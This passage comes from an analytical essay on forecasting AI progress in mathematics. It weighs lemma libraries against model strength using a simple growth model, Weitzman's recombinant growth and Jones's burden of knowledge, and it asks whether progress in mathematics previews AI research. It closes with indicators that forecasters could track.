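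Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* explains that an update to the benchmark on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so scores from before and after that date aren't strictly comparable. Todd's forecast was still wrong, because models had already passed 32% on the old version.

A projection can also be right about current models but of little use for predicting the next ones. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that ChatGPT Agent solved 27% of the problems in one run and 49% at least once in 16 runs. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, and Epoch AI estimated that further runs might add another six points. Newer models far exceeded that total, so repeated runs of one model were a poor guide to what better models would do.

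### Did anyone include stored results?

None of these accounts mentions a growing store of proved results as a reason for a forecast. In early 2025 Todd based his expectations on four drivers: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation spent on each answer, and better software for agents. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey who gave reasons mostly extrapolated from past scores or judged how hard the problems were.

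LEAP's forecasters wrote over 600,000 words of reasoning in the panel's first three surveys. In the summary of what they wrote about the Millennium problems, the optimists cite olympiad medals, FrontierMath scores and the fact that proofs can be checked. The pessimists argue that such problems require "developing new concepts and mathematical rules". The summary mentions Lean only as a tool that could help a model. Individual forecasters may have thought about libraries, but too few wrote about them to affect the summary.

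This omission probably didn't cause the errors. Todd gives two other reasons for his own errors. He didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged the early part of the curve, where a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A library term would have fixed neither mistake. FrontierMath problems also require answers instead of formal proofs, so the benchmark was never well suited to showing the effects of a lemma library.

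A more general problem is that researchers know little about why models succeed. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) argues that this leaves everyone with a poor sense of what AI will be able to do next, though its author still expects AI to keep improving.

### What each view predicts

If provers' mathematical ability depends mostly on a large shared library, their progress should follow the library's coverage. Provers should do well in combinatorics and number theory, where mathlib has many of the necessary definitions, and badly in Riemannian geometry. Their results in a field should improve soon after its basic theory enters mathlib, even if nobody releases a better model.

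The Navier–Stokes result is a problem for this prediction because it belongs to partial differential equations, where mathlib's gaps make most leading theorems hard even to state. OpenAI's agents did not need those gaps filled, because they could write their argument as an ordinary paper. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) notes that about half of the AI systems that claimed gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad worked purely in natural language, and raises the possibility that such systems will be enough for all of mathematics. Library coverage is therefore a better guide to which theorems will have formal proofs than to which ones AI can prove.

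If strong models matter most, many fields should improve together when a better model comes out. The jump in FrontierMath scores after o3's release fits this pattern. So does the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson," cited in *The Shape of Math To Come*, that general methods using more computation keep overtaking solutions experts design for one domain.

If systems benefit most from abstractions they discover themselves, each discovery should make later ones easier. A system with a fixed model and a fixed budget would then prove more theorems in its tenth month than in its first. We would not expect this under either of the other views, so it would be the most distinctive evidence for library learning.

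### A simple model of the loop

Suppose a library contains L useful lemmas, and in each round of work provers add more according to the formula

new lemmas = a × Lᵖ

Here *a* covers everything apart from the library, such as the quality of the model and the amount of compute. The exponent *p* measures how much existing lemmas help produce new ones. If *p* is 0, the library makes no difference. If *p* is 1, doubling the library doubles the number of lemmas added per round, and if *p* is 0.5, doubling it raises that number by about 41%.

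Start with L = 100 and a = 0.1. With p = 1, the first round adds 10 lemmas, and the library has about 259 after ten rounds. With p = 0.5, the first round adds only one, and the library has about 110 after ten. Most of this gap comes from the slower start, because the same a now multiplies 10 instead of 100. For a fairer comparison, we can adjust a so that the first round always adds 10 lemmas:

| Rounds | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
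|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 222 | 259 |
| 20 | 300 | 393 | 673 |
| 50 | 600 | 1,203 | 11,739 |

After ten rounds, libraries of 222 and 259 lemmas would be hard to tell apart in real data. After 50, the library with p = 1 is nearly ten times as large as the one with p = 0.5. A forecaster could therefore get the next few years right with almost any value of p and still be badly wrong about the longer term. Values above 1 soon lead to explosive growth. With p = 1.5 and the same first round, the library has 338 lemmas after ten rounds and about 5,300 after 20.

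Nobody can tell from a library's size alone whether its growth comes from a loop or from steadily improving models and more compute. Suppose p is 0, so stored lemmas don't help, but better models and more compute raise the number of new lemmas by 10% each round. Provers then add 10 lemmas, then 11, then 12.1 on average, and the library has 259 after ten rounds. This is exactly the same growth as with p = 1 and a constant a.

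To measure p, researchers would have to hold the model, the budget and the type of problem fixed while changing the size of the library. If a system adds 1,000 lemmas per round with a library of 10,000 and 1,200 with a library of 20,000, then p is log₂ 1.2, or about 0.26.

### What we know about p

The evidence so far is indirect, but it suggests p depends on the problems. ProofEvolve's library helped far more when researchers had built later theorems out of earlier ones than it did on ordinary competition problems. A theory whose theorems build on one another may therefore have a much higher p than a mixed collection of problems. The Flyspeck experiment suggests p could even be negative when search is poor.

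Mathlib's own growth is weak evidence of how much a library speeds up further work. Between Rothgang's two counts, the number of theorems rose by 24% and the number of contributors by 18%, so the added contributors could account for most of the growth. Contributors may also have worked faster because they had better AI tools, which would not be an effect of the library.

The number of lemmas in a library is also a poor measure of what a prover can do with it, because trivial lemmas count as much as important ones. The Riemann hypothesis library still proved the same main theorems after most of its code was removed. But a few good definitions in Riemannian geometry could make it possible to state hundreds of theorems in Lean for the first time.

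A better, more direct measure of reach would be the share of a fixed list of theorems that a fixed model can prove within a fixed budget. Researchers could replace L in the formula with this share until the prover solved nearly the whole list and they needed a harder one. The list should cover several fields, because a library can greatly extend a prover's reach in one field without extending it in another.

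### Too many combinations

In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman proposed a model of "recombinant growth", in which people create new ideas by combining old ones. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas, because n ideas form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Mathlib's 420,000 theorems and definitions form about 88 billion pairs, and doubling the library would roughly quadruple that number. If every pair were equally likely to lead to a new lemma, and provers could examine them all, p would be close to 2.

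But someone has to examine the pairs. At one cent each, examining all of mathlib's pairs would cost about $880 million, so a budget of $1 million would cover 100 million pairs, or 0.11% of the total. If mathlib doubled in size, the same budget would still cover 100 million pairs, but only 0.03% of the total. The number of new lemmas would not rise unless the extra material also made promising pairs easier to recognise, so p would be close to 0.

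Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth may be our capacity to turn possible combinations into something usable, since there will be far more combinations than we can try. In theorem proving, that capacity consists mainly of compute, premise selection and the model's judgement about what to try next. Claude's work on the zeros of the zeta function illustrates this limit, since anyone could already have combined the same papers.

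Weitzman's argument therefore implies that good search and strong models matter more than simply storing more lemmas. Abstraction can also help, because one general lemma can replace a thousand special cases, which reduces the number of pairs to consider.

### The burden of knowledge

Accumulated results also take time to learn, so as a field grows, newcomers have to learn more before they can contribute something new. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the "burden of knowledge" in a 2009 paper. He found that inventors were getting older at their first invention, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams.

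This burden is much lighter for AI systems. A developer can train a model once and run thousands of copies, whereas every new mathematician has to start from the beginning. A formal library also helps, because a prover can cite a lemma without learning its proof, though it still has to find the lemma.

People still have to do all the work of understanding new mathematics themselves, which could slow the parts of the loop that depend on them. Mathlib's 28 maintainers have to understand a new theory well enough to judge its definitions, however quickly a machine wrote it. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, expects AI's rapid progress to continue for at least another year, but warns that unless academic mathematics adapts, human understanding could stall, and perhaps mathematical progress with it.

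A forecaster should treat the number of theorems AI can prove and the amount of mathematics people understand as separate quantities. Provers could keep adding theorems while the shared, well-organised part of the library grew no faster than its reviewers could check additions.

### Is mathematics a preview of AI research?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI's rapid progress in mathematics will soon extend to AI research. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In his account, models succeeded in mathematics through great persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields. He thinks AI research offers many opportunities to do the same. For example, someone could have invented the transformer, the design used in most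 language models, two years sooner, because the ideas behind it already existed.

Patel quotes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that the systems solved a Millennium Prize Problem without that ability. He adds that the ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because a laboratory can use methods that work without a beautiful theory of why they do.

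If Patel is right about how the proofs came about, recombining existing ideas can take a prover much further than supporters of library learning expected. New abstractions may still matter later. Ord's objection concerns the part of mathematics where they would matter most, and solving hard problems that people have already posed is weak evidence of the ability to pose new ones.

Patel also cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that Anthropic's use of AI probably explained most of the acceleration. This is good evidence that AI helps to build better AI, but it doesn't show whether the effect will grow or fade with each generation, just as one year of fast growth in the lemma model would not be enough to determine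 p.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful about that second question. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he considers a loop in which AI keeps finding more efficient ways to use a fixed pool of compute for AI research, and he thinks the evidence is too weak to expect it to last through many orders of magnitude of improvement. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, puts that chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

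In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Such estimates call for caution, because Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and Erdil, another sceptic, says in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* that he had been too pessimistic about mathematics. But an error about mathematics need not carry over to AI research, where checking a new idea can take far more time and money.

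### Fields without a kernel

Mathematics has two advantages that other fields mostly lack. A kernel can check a proof with little computation and almost no error, so developers can reward a model for every correct proof. A proved lemma also stays true wherever its assumptions hold, so a prover can build on earlier results without testing them again.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel responds to Cindy Wu's objection that AI research is hard because somebody has to define a good measure of success. A system that optimises a bad measure can score well without becoming more capable. Patel answers that useful measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that improvements often generalise. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it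 turned out to work for many other tasks.

This reply shows that AI research has usable tests, but they are much weaker than a kernel's. A kernel accepts only a proof of the exact theorem stated, whereas a better score on a video game only suggests greater general ability. A training method that works for a small model may also fail for a large one. Researchers must keep checking that each improvement is real, which takes compute they could have used to find the next one.

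Small error rates also limit how many stored results a system can safely build on. If a conclusion depends on 100 earlier results, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 37%. With 300 results, roughly the number of layers below mathlib's deepest entries, it falls to 5%. Scientists can avoid much of this danger by testing a conclusion directly, but then reusing old results saves them less work.

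Software verification is most like mathematics, since Lean can check proofs about programs and VeriBase already reuses functions together with theorems about them. Ordinary programming also allows exact reuse, but tests catch only some errors. In laboratory sciences, a stored result may depend on equipment or conditions that nobody recorded, and rechecking it could take months.

Less exact kinds of reuse carry over more easily. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, studied public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better methods of filtering it and generating more. These methods accumulate and spread between projects, but researchers have to adapt and retest them, so using them is closer to soft reuse than to citing a lemma.

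AI's record in mathematics is a reasonable guide to how fast it could improve at tasks with quick, reliable tests, but a much weaker guide to its progress in fields where a wrong result can stay in the literature for years.

### What forecasters could track

Four measurements would help forecasters decide how much weight to give libraries:

| Indicator | A sign that libraries matter | A sign that models matter more |
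|---|---|---|
| Reuse rate | A growing share of stored lemmas helps with at least two problems | Most lemmas still help with only one |
| Gain at equal compute | The gain lasts when researchers switch to a better model | The gain shrinks with each new model |
| Drop outside mathlib | New models lose as many points as old ones | The drop almost disappears |
| Time from proof to shared library | Fields that share results sooner prove later theorems faster | The delay makes no difference to later proofs |

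The reuse rate needs the most careful interpretation. LEGO-Prover's lemmas almost never helped with a second problem, while many of DreamProver's did, so a single average across systems would hide the difference. A high rate also doesn't show that the lemmas save work, since a prover may cite a lemma it could have proved instantly. The gain at equal compute avoids this problem because it includes the compute used to build the library.

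To measure the drop in performance outside mathlib, forecasters could start by running current models on TaoBench. A smaller drop than the original provers had would suggest that models now cope better with unfamiliar definitions, but it could also mean that they saw Tao's book and its Lean version more often in training. Researchers would need to test the models on a new set of definitions to be sure.

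The time from proof to shared library can be measured to at least two useful endpoints, the first citation by an unrelated project and acceptance into mathlib. For the Riemann hypothesis library, this time is counted from its release on 20 November 2026. Forecasters should include results that are still waiting when they estimate the typical delay, because averaging only the finished cases will make the process look faster than it is.

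A yearly test could separate the effects of better models and larger libraries. Researchers would keep an old model and an old version of mathlib, then test the old and new models with both the old and new versions of the library on new theorems that neither model had seen. Each model would need the same budget and a search tool, since the old one wouldn't know the newest lemmas. Suppose the old model proves 40 of 100 theorems with the old library and 44 with the new one, while the new model proves 70 and 78. The new model adds 30 to 34 theorems, and the new library adds 4 to 8. The library adds more with the better model, which would be evidence against the idea that stronger models have less use for stored lemmas.
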